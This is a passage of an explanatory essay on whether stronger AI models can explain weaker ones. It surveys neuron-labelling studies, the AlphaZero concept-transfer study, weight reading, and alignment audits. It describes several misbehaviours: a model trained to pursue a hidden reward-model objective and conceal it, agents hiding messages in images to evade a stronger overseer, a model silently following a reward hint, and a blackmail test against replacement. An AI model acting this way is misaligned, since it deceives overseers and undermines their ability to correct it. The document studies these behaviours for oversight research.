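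The theorem also implies little about chess. C(y|x) is small there because a short program with unlimited time could find the best move in any position by trying every continuation. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that they leave out running time. They also acknowledge that nobody can realistically compute the complexity of a real environment, so they hypothesize that real environments are complex. Their evidence is that programs could not write text well enough until large language models appeared.

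They conclude that researchers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for a particular use, and that AI governance should assume explanations will always be incomplete. This is good advice even if the theorem is weaker than it first appears.

### Are the valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, goes further and argues by contradiction. If somebody could fully explain a language model, there would be a set of human-readable rules describing what it does on every input. Those rules would be equivalent to an expert system, a kind of program that engineers in the 1980s built by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems have proved weaker than language models, so the rules cannot cover everything the model can do. Cheng concludes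 that nobody could fully explain the model.

The argument is weakest where it generalizes from the expert systems that people built to all possible rules. The rules engineers got from specialists were not good enough, but that doesn't show that every readable set of rules would also fall short, including any that researchers might one day extract from a trained network.

Cheng replies that the obstacle is one of principle, because expertise consists of many quantities that continuously affect each other. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. His best wrist angle depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he has used, which depends on his earlier wrist angle. Cheng thinks that separate rules can't capture this. But Newton's equations for three bodies also describe quantities that continuously affect each other, and they take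 only a few lines. A language model running on a computer is also discrete. It has a finite number of parameters, each stored in a fixed number of bits, and written instructions for combining them. People can't read all of this because there is too much of it, and Cheng says that the amount is not the real obstacle.

Even if the argument worked, it would show only that the rules fail to capture something the model can do. Cheng's conclusion that they miss exactly the valuable part also requires the premise that whatever rules can capture has little value. But payroll programs and route planners are made of readable rules, and people find them valuable. Cheng doesn't conclude that people must lose control, and recommends restricting what AI systems have permission to do, because such restrictions work even if nobody understands the system's internal state.

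### What a better explainer can't change

None of these limits depends on how capable the explainer is. If no 100-bit string describes a lending policy exactly, even a superintelligence can't find one. A more capable explainer can only choose better what to leave out, as with Sarkar's limit on how much a reader can take in. Cheng rejects even this use of a more capable explainer, because someone would then have to explain the larger system. That is a reason to doubt the explanation, but it doesn't mean that no good explanation exists.

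A more capable explainer could give more useful explanations, but it could also be better at deceiving the reader. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could tailor believable lies to a particular person's abilities. The reader may not be able to tell from the explanation alone whether it is useful or misleading.

Another AI could read a much longer explanation than a person could, but Yampolskiy thinks the problem would remain because the explanation would be either inaccurate or tied to one system's way of encoding information. The second AI might be able to use an exact, system-specific explanation, but people would then have to trust that AI's judgement.

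People can also learn to understand shorter explanations. A chess player who knows that a "fork" is an attack on two pieces at once can understand in one word what would take a beginner a sentence. People need to learn the word only once, just as the translator between programming languages needs to be written only once. If people could learn new concepts from a superhuman system, they could follow shorter explanations of what it does.

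### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this in chess, where computers have been better than people for decades. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they looked for concepts that AlphaZero used and human players did not, and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In each position, the search produces a preferred line of play and some worse ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that AlphaZero prefers a line because it contains more of some concept. They looked for a list of weights v, most of them zero, such that

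v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each move, where z⁺ is the network's activation in the preferred line and z⁻ its activation in a worse one. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, they reversed the inequality.

An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes how the researchers chose which concepts to keep. To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training, they began with positions in which a stronger and a weaker version of it chose different moves. They then trained a weaker version of the network on AlphaZero's moves in example positions for each concept, and tested whether it improved on new positions involving the same concept. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

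To find concepts that were new to people, the researchers compared the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with its activations on the same number from human games. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 independent patterns of activation and the human games 7,857. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the AlphaZero patterns than from the human ones. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates and left less than 2 per cent of the original set.

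In one example, Black's king looks vulnerable, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board, which takes the pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond. According to Schut and colleagues, this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

The grandmasters tried to find the best moves in examples like this before and after studying AlphaZero's choices. Schut and colleagues report that the results suggest the players got better at finding moves that matched AlphaZero's. The players' comments also indicated that they understood and appreciated its plans.

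The sample was only four players, and the researchers had already selected the concepts for being teachable. The 97.6 per cent of candidates that failed the test are not all beyond human understanding, because the test used a neural network as the student, and some candidates probably applied to only one position. But the results don't show whether people could have learned them. The grandmasters were also about as close to AlphaZero's level as any human could be, so a casual player might have learned much less.

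Still, the study is evidence against Yampolskiy's general statement that "if superintelligence explained itself we would not understand it". At least in chess, people seem able to learn some ideas from a system that plays better than any of them. The study doesn't refute his narrower claim that we would be unable to understand certain decisions, because learning some of a system's ideas doesn't show that people could learn all of them.

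The grandmasters learned from examples, not from a written explanation, and Schut and colleagues say the concepts are difficult to name without oversimplifying them. The examples gave the players a feel for AlphaZero's plans but none of the numbers behind them. The clerk who calculates a model's output by hand is in the opposite position, with every number but probably no idea why the model produced its answer. The players' feel for the plans may be enough to improve their chess, but it is less certain to help with oversight. The study measured how often the players agreed with AlphaZero, and a player who has learned to agree with it may also agree when it is wrong.

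## Stronger models explaining weaker ones

If step 2 is a practical claim about search, experiments can test it. OpenAI ran the first large one in May 2023, using GPT-4, then its most capable model, to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. This is an example of automated interpretability, the use of AI models to describe the internal parts or states of AI models. Such work has since grown from labeling single neurons to investigating whole models.

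### How GPT-4 described a neuron

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 both to describe neurons and to test the descriptions. GPT-4 first read short texts in which each token was labelled with a neuron's activation, and wrote a brief description of what gives that neuron a high activation. Then GPT-4 received only the description and some test texts, and simulated the neuron by predicting its activation for each token. A description's score is the correlation between the simulated and real activations. The score is 1 if the two rise and fall in perfect proportion, and about 0 if the description doesn't help predict the activations.

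Most neurons fire rarely, so a handful of random texts might not make a given neuron fire. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) explains that the researchers therefore ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and showed GPT-4 the 20 that made the neuron fire most strongly. For one version of the score, they tested GPT-4's description on a mix of random texts and texts that made the neuron fire strongly.

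Suppose GPT-4 describes a neuron as responding to "days of the week". The table shows invented activations for one test sentence, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | The | shop | shuts | on | Wednesday | afternoons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation (a) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Simulated activation (s) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

Each row averages 2, so the score is

r = Σ(a − 2)(s − 2) / √(Σ(a − 2)² × Σ(s − 2)²) = 70 / √(62 × 80) ≈ 0.99

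Now suppose the neuron ignores every day except Wednesday. For "The shop shuts on Thursday afternoons", the simulator would make the same predictions as before, but the real activations might be 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Over both sentences, the score is only 0.63. The same wrong description can score 0.99 or 0.63, depending on which sentences are in the test.

Correlation also doesn't show whether the neuron's firing has any effect. For a more direct test, researchers can replace the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL runs, and measure how far its next-token probabilities shift. They then measure the shift when they use the neuron's average activation instead. The score is one minus the ratio of the first shift to the second, so shifts of 0.03 and 0.10 would give 0.7. This test takes a lot of compute, and Bills and colleagues mostly relied on correlation, which they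 considered a reasonable substitute.

### What the scores depended on

OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that the description accounted for most of what makes the neuron fire strongly. The vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4's descriptions were worse than people's. Most of the well-described neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to explain many of the interesting ones.

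Average scores rose slowly with the explainer's capability, which directly supports step 2. Scores also fell steeply when the researchers used larger target models. This may be because scores depend on how far the explainer is ahead of its target or, as OpenAI suggested, because the later layers of a large network are harder to explain. Two further results show how much the target matters when the explainer stays the same. First, scores rose when the researchers trained models with a different activation function (the fixed function σ that each neuron applies).

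The other result came from having GPT-4 describe weighted combinations of neurons instead of single neurons. The researchers started with a random combination, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the weights so that the combination matched the simulated activations better, and repeated the process. In one layer, the average score was 0.147 for single neurons and 0.718 for these combinations. Some of that increase is expected, because the procedure tunes each combination to raise its score. Still, GPT-4 did far better with a different unit to describe, without being any more capable.

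### High scores, unfaithful descriptions

Four months later, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the best descriptions, drawn from the roughly 1,700 (0.6 per cent of the total) that scored at least 0.8. The neurons fired on 64 per cent of the phrases that fitted their descriptions, and only 50 per cent of the phrases that made them fire fitted the descriptions. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

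These descriptions carried information, since randomly assigned ones had no success. But the descriptions GPT-4 scored higher did not do better in the new test (the correlation was −0.1). This may be partly because all 300 scored between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little variation to compare.

Huang and colleagues show how an unfaithful description can get a perfect score. A neuron might fire only on "2000" while its description reads "2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used ten texts, five that made the neuron fire strongly and five chosen at random. The mistake can show up only if at least one of the random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent. A more capable simulator would not help, because the test usually has no text that could reveal the mistake.

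Huang and colleagues also checked whether the neurons did what their descriptions suggested. GPT-2 XL completes the prompt "The year after 2023 is" with the next year. If a neuron labelled "years" really carried the year, then copying in its activation from a prompt about a different year should change the answer to match. They found no evidence that the neurons had this causal role. Some labels may still be right about what their neurons respond to, because the model may spread the concept across many neurons. OpenAI had acknowledged a similar gap between what a neuron responds to and what it does. A neuron that fires on full stops might help the model predict a capital letter or keep count of sentences, and the label "full stops" fits both.

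Writing explanations in plain English also caused difficulty. The researchers had to decide whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003, and they remark that such explanations "often need their own explanations". This small regress comes from the vagueness of words, so a more precise notation might end it, but replacing GPT-4 with a stronger model would not.

### Smaller explainers and better tools

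Later work made automated descriptions better and much cheaper, often without a stronger explainer. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation Transluce, described every neuron in a version of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers used an explainer the same size as its target, 8 billion parameters, and trained it for this one task. On automated measures, its descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. GPT-4's descriptions had not reached that level in 2023, even though GPT-4 was by one estimate about a thousand times larger than its target. The two projects used different targets and tests, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that training for the task can make up for a lack of general capability.

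General capability still helped a little. The research group EleutherAI found that freely available models described features somewhat less well than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1, $8,500 with Claude, and about $200,000 with earlier methods.

Other researchers gave the explainer tools to run experiments. MAIA, which Atkinson and Feucht describe in their notes, is an agent, a system in which a model plans and carries out a series of steps with software tools. To study a neuron in an image model, it can generate a picture, see whether the neuron fires, edit the picture and try again. In OpenAI's basic procedure, GPT-4 saw only texts that the researchers had chosen. OpenAI also raised scores by having GPT-4 think up possible counterexamples and revise its descriptions after seeing how the neuron responded. When researchers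 built artificial neurons whose correct descriptions they already knew, human judges slightly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those that people wrote. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several agents to describe neurons with more than one meaning. Its score is again the correlation between predicted and real activations on new texts, which does not test what effects the neurons have.

Cammarata, who started the 2023 project, now thinks the neurons themselves were less of a problem than they seemed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he recalls that the OpenAI team could interpret about 1.7 per cent of neurons by the most generous measure. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a newer model, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations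 separately. He reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3.

Cammarata blames some of the earlier confusion on poor tools. One neuron that responds to the *Titanic* also seemed to fire on unrelated text, but in many of those cases the next word was "boat". The tool missed this because it covered only the words before each activation. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on the cutoff below which he ignores activations and on what he counts as one job. If he is right, polysemantic neurons are a smaller obstacle to explaining large models than many researchers have assumed. Even if researchers knew what each of 253 million neurons responds to, they would still need to work out how the neurons combine.

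### Reading the weights directly

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a model could work from a network's weights, the numbers that make up most of its parameters, instead of its activations. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of four small networks that had learned to play video games. Astra named the right game for all four without using tools or running the networks. It was 99 per cent sure that one network, with 17,253 weights, played Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. Takehi and colleagues consider this well beyond what they would expect of people.

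Goedecke (2026) disagrees in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*. The networks received each game as a grid, with labels such as "agent" and "moving objects" on the inputs. Three lines of code turn the first layer of weights into a map of where the network looks for each kind of object, and a paddle shows up as a line along the bottom. Goedecke thinks most people could recognise at least three of the games from these maps. Astra did the equivalent calculation without running any code, which is impressive, but people know how to do the calculation.

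The networks were also tiny. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, points out that Astra read raw weights only in networks with 17,000 to 172,000 weights. Kimi K3 has about 16 million times as many parameters as the largest of these. In every experiment on a language model, Astra analysed the weights by writing Python programs, as a human engineer would. Honnibal adds that models from a year or two earlier would have failed at all the tasks, so greater capability did make a difference.

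In one experiment, Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, better at mathematics by editing its weights. Astra could run Python and had a limited number of trial runs. It found that the model kept getting stuck in loops, traced the loops to a pattern that two layers add to the activations, and changed 0.016 per cent of the weights to counteract it. The model's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent, and the share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93 to 33 per cent.

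This is better evidence of a faithful explanation than any of the neuron scores, because Astra identified a cause, and changing that cause changed the behaviour. The result is narrow, though, because the model's makers had already warned that it was prone to loops, and Astra could not improve a different small model that rarely looped. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, found that a standard optimisation method could do the same job while changing an eighth as many weights. It took a couple of calculations of about a minute each, compared with about eight hours for Astra. But Barry worked this out by studying Astra's edit, after Astra had found what was wrong.

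Astra did worst on the question closest to oversight, which was to pick out the sycophantic model, the one that tells users what they want to hear, from a pair of models with 270 million parameters each. In *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026), Astra failed all four attempts when it had only the weights. Once it could see which earlier words each model drew on while reading texts that Astra chose, it picked correctly in all three pairs. Guessing would get all three right one time in eight, so the success is weak evidence. The failure is more telling, since Astra is far more capable than either model and had all of their parameters.

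### What the weaker system knows

A smarter overseer may fail to judge a weaker system for a general reason that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the informed oversight problem. In his original example, someone wants to train an AI to paint original pictures but cannot tell an original from a copy of a picture they have never seen. The AI may have information showing which it has produced, even if it is less intelligent than the overseer.

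Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the problem more formally. A weak agent A chooses an action y, and a strong agent B gives it a reward, B(y). B wants the reward to be a good estimate of y's true value, U(y), given everything A knows. But in choosing y, A may have thought of something B did not. Suppose B wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. A can encode a message in tiny colour variations that look random to B. B must then reward pictures with and without messages equally, so A has no incentive to leave the messages out.

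Cryptography gives a cleaner example. A one-way function is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse. Let O be such a function, and suppose B wants a string y that equals O(111x), where x is any string of 100 bits and 111x is x with three ones in front. A can pick an x at random and compute y instantly. B, who sees only y, might have to try all 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities to find out whether a suitable x exists, which would take about 40,000 years at a billion billion tries per second. Being cleverer than A doesn't help B unless B finds a flaw in the function.

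This case is easy to solve, because A can reveal x and B can check it with one calculation. In Arbital's other example, a partly completed Sudoku, A can likewise prove that its entries are right by showing the finished grid. The hidden message is harder to check, because decoding a message proves that a picture is bad, but no short proof shows that a picture contains no message of any kind. A therefore can't prove that its picture is clean even when it is honest, and it has no reason to volunteer the evidence if it has hidden a message. One proposal for bringing out such evidence is debate, in which a second model argues against the first.

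B could also look at how A arrived at its choice. Arbital notes that B would then have to understand something about how A thinks. Researchers try to get that information by reading activations, and they have measured how much this helps a stronger model.

### Auditing a whole model

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an alignment audit as a systematic investigation of a model for tendencies such as sycophancy or hidden goals. To practise, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether auditors can find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, four teams of people investigated such a model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden goal. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the same task in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

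The target was a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly. A reward model is a program that companies often use during training to score a language model's answers. The researchers first trained the target on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as favoring recipes with chocolate, but others were dangerous, such as disfavoring advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the target to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

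The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much newer and more capable model, chosen partly because it did not know about the earlier auditing game. Depending on the experiment's version, it could talk to the target, search the training data, look up features with a sparse autoencoder (software that splits activations into features), or read activations through a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a few sentences. To win, the auditor had to establish in its final report that the target knew about the supposed biases of reward models as a documented phenomenon, not just list odd habits such as the chocolate. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, using a marking scheme that two of the researchers had tested against their own judgement of 22 reports.

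Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an auditor without the training data won 12 to 15 per cent of the time when it could read activations as text, and less than 3 per cent when it could not, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the auditor, Sonnet 4.6, got the target model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the activations throughout the answer, and found text that connected the behaviour to known biases of reward models.

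The auditor was equally capable in both conditions, so the improvement came from the information available to it. The tool that read the activations had started as a copy of the target, and its later training included none of the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the readings contained information the target itself had learned. The informed oversight problem concerns this kind of information, which the weaker model had and the stronger one did not.

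More evidence did not always help the auditor. When it could search all of the target's training data, readings of activations again raised its success rate. But it did better still when it could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents. With all the data available, it mostly searched the later data, apparently because it expected the fault to be there, and so it could miss the documents. When it had only the first-stage data, it often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once, and the readings added nothing.

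The experiment was easier than a real audit in some ways, since the researchers knew from earlier work which layer was likely to hold the relevant information. Readings from a later layer mentioned particular habits but not reward models. The readings also contained confabulations about the text the target was processing, which an auditor can check against the original. There may be others about the target's reasoning, which are much harder to check. Anthropic calls the exercise a "toy model of misalignment" and interprets the results cautiously.

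Audits can do much better when a model hides nothing. In another test, which Anthropic ran in 2026, a person working with an auditing agent had to say which of five models were saboteurs. The three saboteurs did not try to hide their behaviour. The auditor identified all three with more than 97 per cent confidence, and put the probability of sabotage below 50 per cent for the two harmless models. This shows that stronger tools and human judgement can work well together to detect overt misbehaviour, but it is little evidence of how well they would detect misbehaviour that a model hides.

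A stronger model can therefore explain a good deal about a weaker one, and extra capability helps it write better descriptions, plan experiments and trace faults. Some of the largest improvements, however, came from better access, better tools or a better choice of what to describe. Extra capability alone does not reveal what information the weaker model used, or guarantee a way to recognise the right explanation. If each audit with activation readings had an independent 13 per cent chance of success, 20 audits would have a 94 per cent chance of producing at least one correct report, but somebody would still have to pick it out from the wrong ones. Opus 4.6 could do that in the experiment because the researchers had told it what to look for.

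## Models explaining themselves and their equals

In the audit of the sycophantic Haiku model, one of the tools that helped Sonnet 4.6 had started as a copy of the target. A copy is no more capable than the original, so step 2 may require more capability than is needed to explain a model. If an equal can explain a model, the series in step 3 doesn't need ever stronger systems.

A model might explain itself better than an outside model with the same evidence. Researchers call this advantage privileged access, and Barez and colleagues list it among the core hypotheses of their field. Hayek's limit on complete self-explanation doesn't rule out privileged access, because the hypothesis is about partial descriptions.

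### A copy against a larger model

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, released in November 2025 and revised in February 2026, tests the hypothesis on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers took features that a sparse autoencoder had found in this model, and short descriptions of them from a public database. Each feature is a direction in the model's activations, so it can be written as a list of numbers. The researchers put this list into an explainer's input where a word would normally go, trained the explainer to produce the description, and tested it on 1,550 features it had not seen.

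The explainers included a copy of the target, two of its close relatives, the unrelated Qwen3-8B, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. The 70B model's activations contain 8,192 numbers and the target's contain 4,096, so the researchers added a step to convert the target's activations to the larger size. In one version, the conversion started at random and improved only during the training on descriptions. In the other, before that training, they adjusted the conversion until the target's activation on a text came out close to the 70B model's own activation on the same text.

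| Explainer | Held-out features | Full activations | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy of the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 | |
| Llama-3-8B (its predecessor) | 77.0 | 49.3 | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned | 63.9 | 12.6 | |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned | 74.1 | 33.8 | 54% |

GPT-4.1-mini judged how well each description of a held-out feature matched the one in the database. Full activations have no reference descriptions, so the researchers used simulation scoring, which is the correlation between predicted and real activations, multiplied by 100. The last column gives the correlation between the two models' activations along the same feature directions.

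The copy of the target beat the unaligned 70B model by 12 points on features and 37 on full activations. Alignment cut the gap on features to 2 points without making the 70B model more capable, so much of its difficulty must have come from reading numbers in an unfamiliar arrangement. The gap on full activations was still 16 points after alignment. Even an untrained copy of the target scored 43.3 on full activations, counting the best of five attempts, well above the 70B model after training and alignment.

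These results are usually better evidence that similarity helps than that self-access does. Llama-3-8B, a different model with the same design and very similar training, described the target's features as well as the target's own copy did. When the target was Google's Gemma-2-9B, the version trained to follow instructions scored 57.1, against 43.5 for the copy. An explainer's score also generally rose with its similarity to the target. One exception favours the larger model, as the aligned 70B model tied with the copy, at 45.2 and 45.1, when simulation scoring was used for the held-out features as well.

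The explainers were trained on database descriptions produced by automated interpretability, and some of these were flawed. One feature fires on phrases such as "rather than". Its database description mentions technical terms about computation, but the trained explainer's description correctly identified comparisons and contrasts. A person examined 100 of the explainer's outputs that had scored zero and attributed only about 28 per cent of them to the explainer's mistakes. Flawed database descriptions were the most common cause.

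On two other tasks, the model has a clearer lead over other models in explaining its own behaviour. In one, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint such as "The answer is B". The explainer had to predict whether Qwen would change its answer without the hint, and to what. A trained copy of Qwen was exactly right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for a trained Llama-3.1-8B. Without training, Qwen was right only 9 per cent of the time, because it rarely predicted that the hint had made any difference.

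The other task was to predict what Qwen would answer if researchers replaced one of its activations with one from a different prompt. The copy of Qwen got 64 per cent of the answers exactly right, and Llama got 54 per cent. A copy trained without seeing the replacement activation still got 60 per cent, so most of the first copy's lead over Llama didn't come from reading the activation. A copy may do well at such tasks because it tends to answer questions the same way Qwen does, even if it doesn't know why Qwen gives those answers.

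### Two tests that disagree

Most users don't see activations, so for them an explanation is whatever the model writes about its own answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether such explanations help an observer predict what the model will do next. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then guesses the first model's answer for a patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.

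If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, the score is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. A rise from 80 to 86 per cent gives 0.3, because the explanation removed 6 of the 20 points of error. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, self-explanations scored between 11 and 37 per cent.

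To test for privileged access, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations did better for all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the outside model was stronger. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this record could give them an advantage unrelated to introspection. Gemma 3 models don't do this and had the smallest lead, 1.7 points.

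Self-explanations consistently scored higher than explanations from outside models, but the gap was small. For the GPT-5 family, self-explanations scored 35.9 per cent and outside explanations 31.7 per cent, so the outside explanations provided 88 per cent of the benefit. In the other four families, they provided between 91 and 95 per cent. Apparently, any good model that had reached the same answer could provide most of the benefit.

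Between 5 and 15 per cent of self-explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on into four men and swerving into four women. It drove on, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) found no privileged access. The researchers looked for surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations and ran experiments to find the cause. In 26 of 30 answers, for instance, Gemma-3-27B said that a function returned numbers from 2 to 9 when it really returned 2 to 11. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", had misled the model, which made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

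Each experiment tests whether a change to the prompt makes a large difference to how often the behaviour occurs, which provides a question with a known answer. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer such questions about themselves and each other, using 23,944 examples each time. If either model had privileged access, it should have learned more about itself than the other model did from the same examples. However, each model answered questions about the other as well as the other did about itself.

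Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the hint experiment, with nearly the same pair of models, came out differently. The effect may be fragile, and they note that Binder and colleagues (2024) found no effect with hints when they compared GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. Alternatively, the questions Karvonen and colleagues used may be so varied that both models were still learning how the target generally behaves, and an advantage from self-knowledge would appear only with more training data.

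The difference in training may explain part of the conflict. The outsiders in the February test had not been trained on the behaviour of the model they were explaining, whereas those in August had been trained on almost 24,000 examples of it. Privileged access could be an early advantage that an outsider can overcome with enough training data. The feature experiment fits this reading, since a copy of Llama reached 71 per cent of its final score with less than 1 per cent of the training data, and Qwen only 35 per cent. But it doesn't explain the hint results, where the outsider trained on the same data and stayed 25 points behind. The copy may have had an easier task there because it could answer the question as if the hint were missing, and compare. That shortcut is much harder to use when predicting how a small edit would affect a long, free-form answer.

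The disagreement matters less for step 2 than for the study of introspection, because an explainer of the same size did well either way. All the 8-billion-parameter models in the August test matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model that was given the same conversations but had no training on the target. But Claude Opus had designed the experiments Qwen3-8B learned from. To remove that help, the researchers had a larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, run the experiments on itself, and after training it also came close to Opus 4.8 on new cases.

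### Turning an activation into text and back

Training an explainer on correct descriptions works only if somebody has them, and nobody has a list of correct descriptions for everything in a model's activations. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, try to do without one. The method uses three copies of a model:

1. The target reads a text, and researchers record its activation, h, at one token in a middle or late layer.
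2. A second copy, the verbalizer, receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
3. A third copy, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and produces a list of numbers, ĥ, as its guess at the original activation.
4. Training adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor to make ĥ closer to h, while the target stays fixed.

The error for one activation is ‖h − ĥ‖², the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. The reconstructor learns from this error directly. The verbalizer learns by trial and error: it writes descriptions, and training makes those that led to better reconstructions more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

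FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing h̄ every time gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If activations had an average squared distance of 0.50 from h̄ and reconstructions had one of 0.15 from the originals, the FVE would be 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The verbalizer could write gibberish as long as the reconstructor learned to decode it, and in some early runs the text did become garbled while the FVE rose. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be attending to at the end of each text. This initial training alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

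Opus 4.5 was stronger than two of the three targets, so the method had some help from a more capable model in those cases. The third target was its successor, Opus 4.6, whose autoencoder did best in four of five tests of whether the readings contained information known to be in the text. The comparison wasn't controlled, but it gives no sign that the first summaries must come from a model more capable than the target.

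### Testing the readings

One way to test a reading is to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it usually completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The reading at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had chosen the rhyme before it began the second line. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in this reading. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at the line break.

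When the edit was strong enough, the "rabbit" endings disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common ones. The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction instead of adding the difference, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme.

Adding numbers that stand for "mouse" might make any model write "mouse", whether or not it had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions, indicated a reward for even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the readings and applied the difference as before, it gave odd numbers much more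 often. The edited text didn't name any odd number, so the readings seem to have captured something that affected the choice. However, the behaviour was fragile and didn't appear when the researchers tried it through Anthropic's public service.

The readings have also shown signs that a model is treating a situation as a test without saying so. One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him and voiced no suspicion, but a reading included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

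To measure how common this is, Anthropic took readings at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response if any reading referred to a test. It found signs of awareness in 16 per cent of responses in a test of destructive coding, where the model never mentioned being tested, and on 26 per cent of problems in a well-known programming benchmark. Counting a response because of a single reading could produce many false alarms. If each reading had a 0.5 per cent chance of referring to a test by mistake, 22 per cent of responses would be counted by mistake. But the rate in ordinary conversations was below 1 per cent, which is good evidence that mistakes on that scale don't happen there.

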